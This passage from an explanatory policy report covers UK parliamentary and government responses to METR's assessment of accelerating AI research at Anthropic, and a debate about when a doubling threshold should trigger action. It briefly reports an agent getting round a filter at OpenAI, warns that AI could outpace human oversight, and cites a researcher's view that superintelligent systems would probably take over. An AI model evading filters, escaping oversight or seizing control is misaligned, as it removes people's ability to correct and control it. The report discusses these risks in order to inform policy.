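The clearest response to METR's report came from the British House of Commons committee on business and science. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the complete text of METR's assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had until 4 December to provide it or justify each redaction. METR's work caused this decision, but so far the committee had only asked for evidence and had not restricted anything.

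The committee had already asked the four companies in September to attend an October hearing, with questions about mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It has since called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator that could pause risky training. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* attributes this to weaknesses raised in the hearings, including that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee could have reached that conclusion from the companies' own policies, without knowing how fast Anthropic's research was moving.

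Another Commons committee had written to the government in September to ask whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. It gave the attack on Hugging Face as its reason for asking (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

In November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and pressed Amodei and the chairman of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He told MPs that the AI Security Institute had written to him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating. The institute believed, with much uncertainty, that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

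The passages of the letter quoted in press reports don't mention METR, but UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that the letter warned that AI may already be crossing safety thresholds. The institute attributed this claim partly to AI companies themselves. Anthropic's filing is an obvious candidate for the source, so the measurements may have reached the prime minister through the company's own announcement.

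But Burnham had a more immediate reason to act. A cyber attack had just hit the government department that pays benefits and pensions, and he said it had probably involved AI tools. He told MPs that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He might well have set up the Cabinet committee because of these attacks alone. The evidence on acceleration probably did more to shape his questions to the companies.

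The two bills in the US Congress on companies' internal use of AI date from June and July, so METR's November findings can't have caused them. There is no public sign that Congress has issued the subpoena Mowshowitz wants or that a federal agency has acted on the findings.

### When to act

People who accept METR's estimate still disagree about when it should change what companies do. Some would wait for a factor of two, some would act sooner, and others would wait for evidence of harm.

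The best argument for acting at a factor of two is that Anthropic chose the number before it knew when it would reach it. Without a fixed threshold, a company can always decide that the current figure isn't quite high enough, though any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Doubling is also easy to explain. Acting at that point can also leave time to respond, since METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

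A threshold set at exactly a factor of two requires a better measurement than anyone has. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord gets a factor of about 1.4 from the same scores by treating part of the rise as a one-off jump from the larger training run behind Claude Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Neither Ord nor Shlegeris could settle whether the threshold has been crossed using public evidence.

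Those who would act earlier point out that a benchmark shows an acceleration only after the research has happened, and that safeguards then take time to build. Suppose that scores reveal the doubling three months late and the safeguards take another year. (These numbers are invented.) Over the 15 months, the company makes this much progress, measured in months at the old pace:

pace stays at double: 15 × 2 = 30 months

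pace starts at double and doubles again every six months: 2 × (6 / ln 2) × (2^(15/6) − 1) ≈ 81 months

In the second case, the safeguards arrive nearly seven years late by the old standard, and they may no longer suit the models they are supposed to control. According to Rodriguez, METR can't rule out that progress will get a lot faster within six months. The AI Security Institute also warned in its letter to Burnham that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after the process has begun, UA.News reports. Burnham said that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too late.

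The weakness of this view is that almost any measurement can justify acting early, including one that later turns out to be wrong. If Ord is right, a government that had ordered a slowdown in November would have done considerable harm because of a misread chart. Fist and colleagues try to avoid this by having governments prepare now but act only if a company crosses a threshold. They also want any early step to have few downsides or be useful even if automated research proves harmless, not to disadvantage cautious companies, and to leave people free to use existing AI.

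The argument for waiting for harm before acting is partly that faster research isn't harmful in itself. It could bring better medicines sooner and speed up safety work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so the models may be improving much more slowly at whatever would make them dangerous. A government that restricts research because of a forecast could do definite damage to prevent harm that might not happen, whereas after an incident it knows what went wrong and can fix that. Companies also find it harder to dispute an incident than an estimate. OpenAI stopped much of its most advanced work within days of an agent getting round a filter, without anyone having to agree on how much research was speeding up.

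This policy would be sound if we could be sure of recovering from the first serious harm. The incidents of 2026 were recoverable, but those who want to act earlier worry that a future one might not be. Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks such systems would probably take over. Even someone who puts the chance of a takeover at a small fraction of his estimate can't sensibly wait for one before acting.

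Much of the disagreement comes from people having different actions in mind. Recording what agents do inside a company costs little but takes months to set up, so it makes sense to start well before a factor of two, even if the estimates are too uncertain to justify stopping research. A company that starts keeping records only after harm occurs may not be able to find out how it happened.
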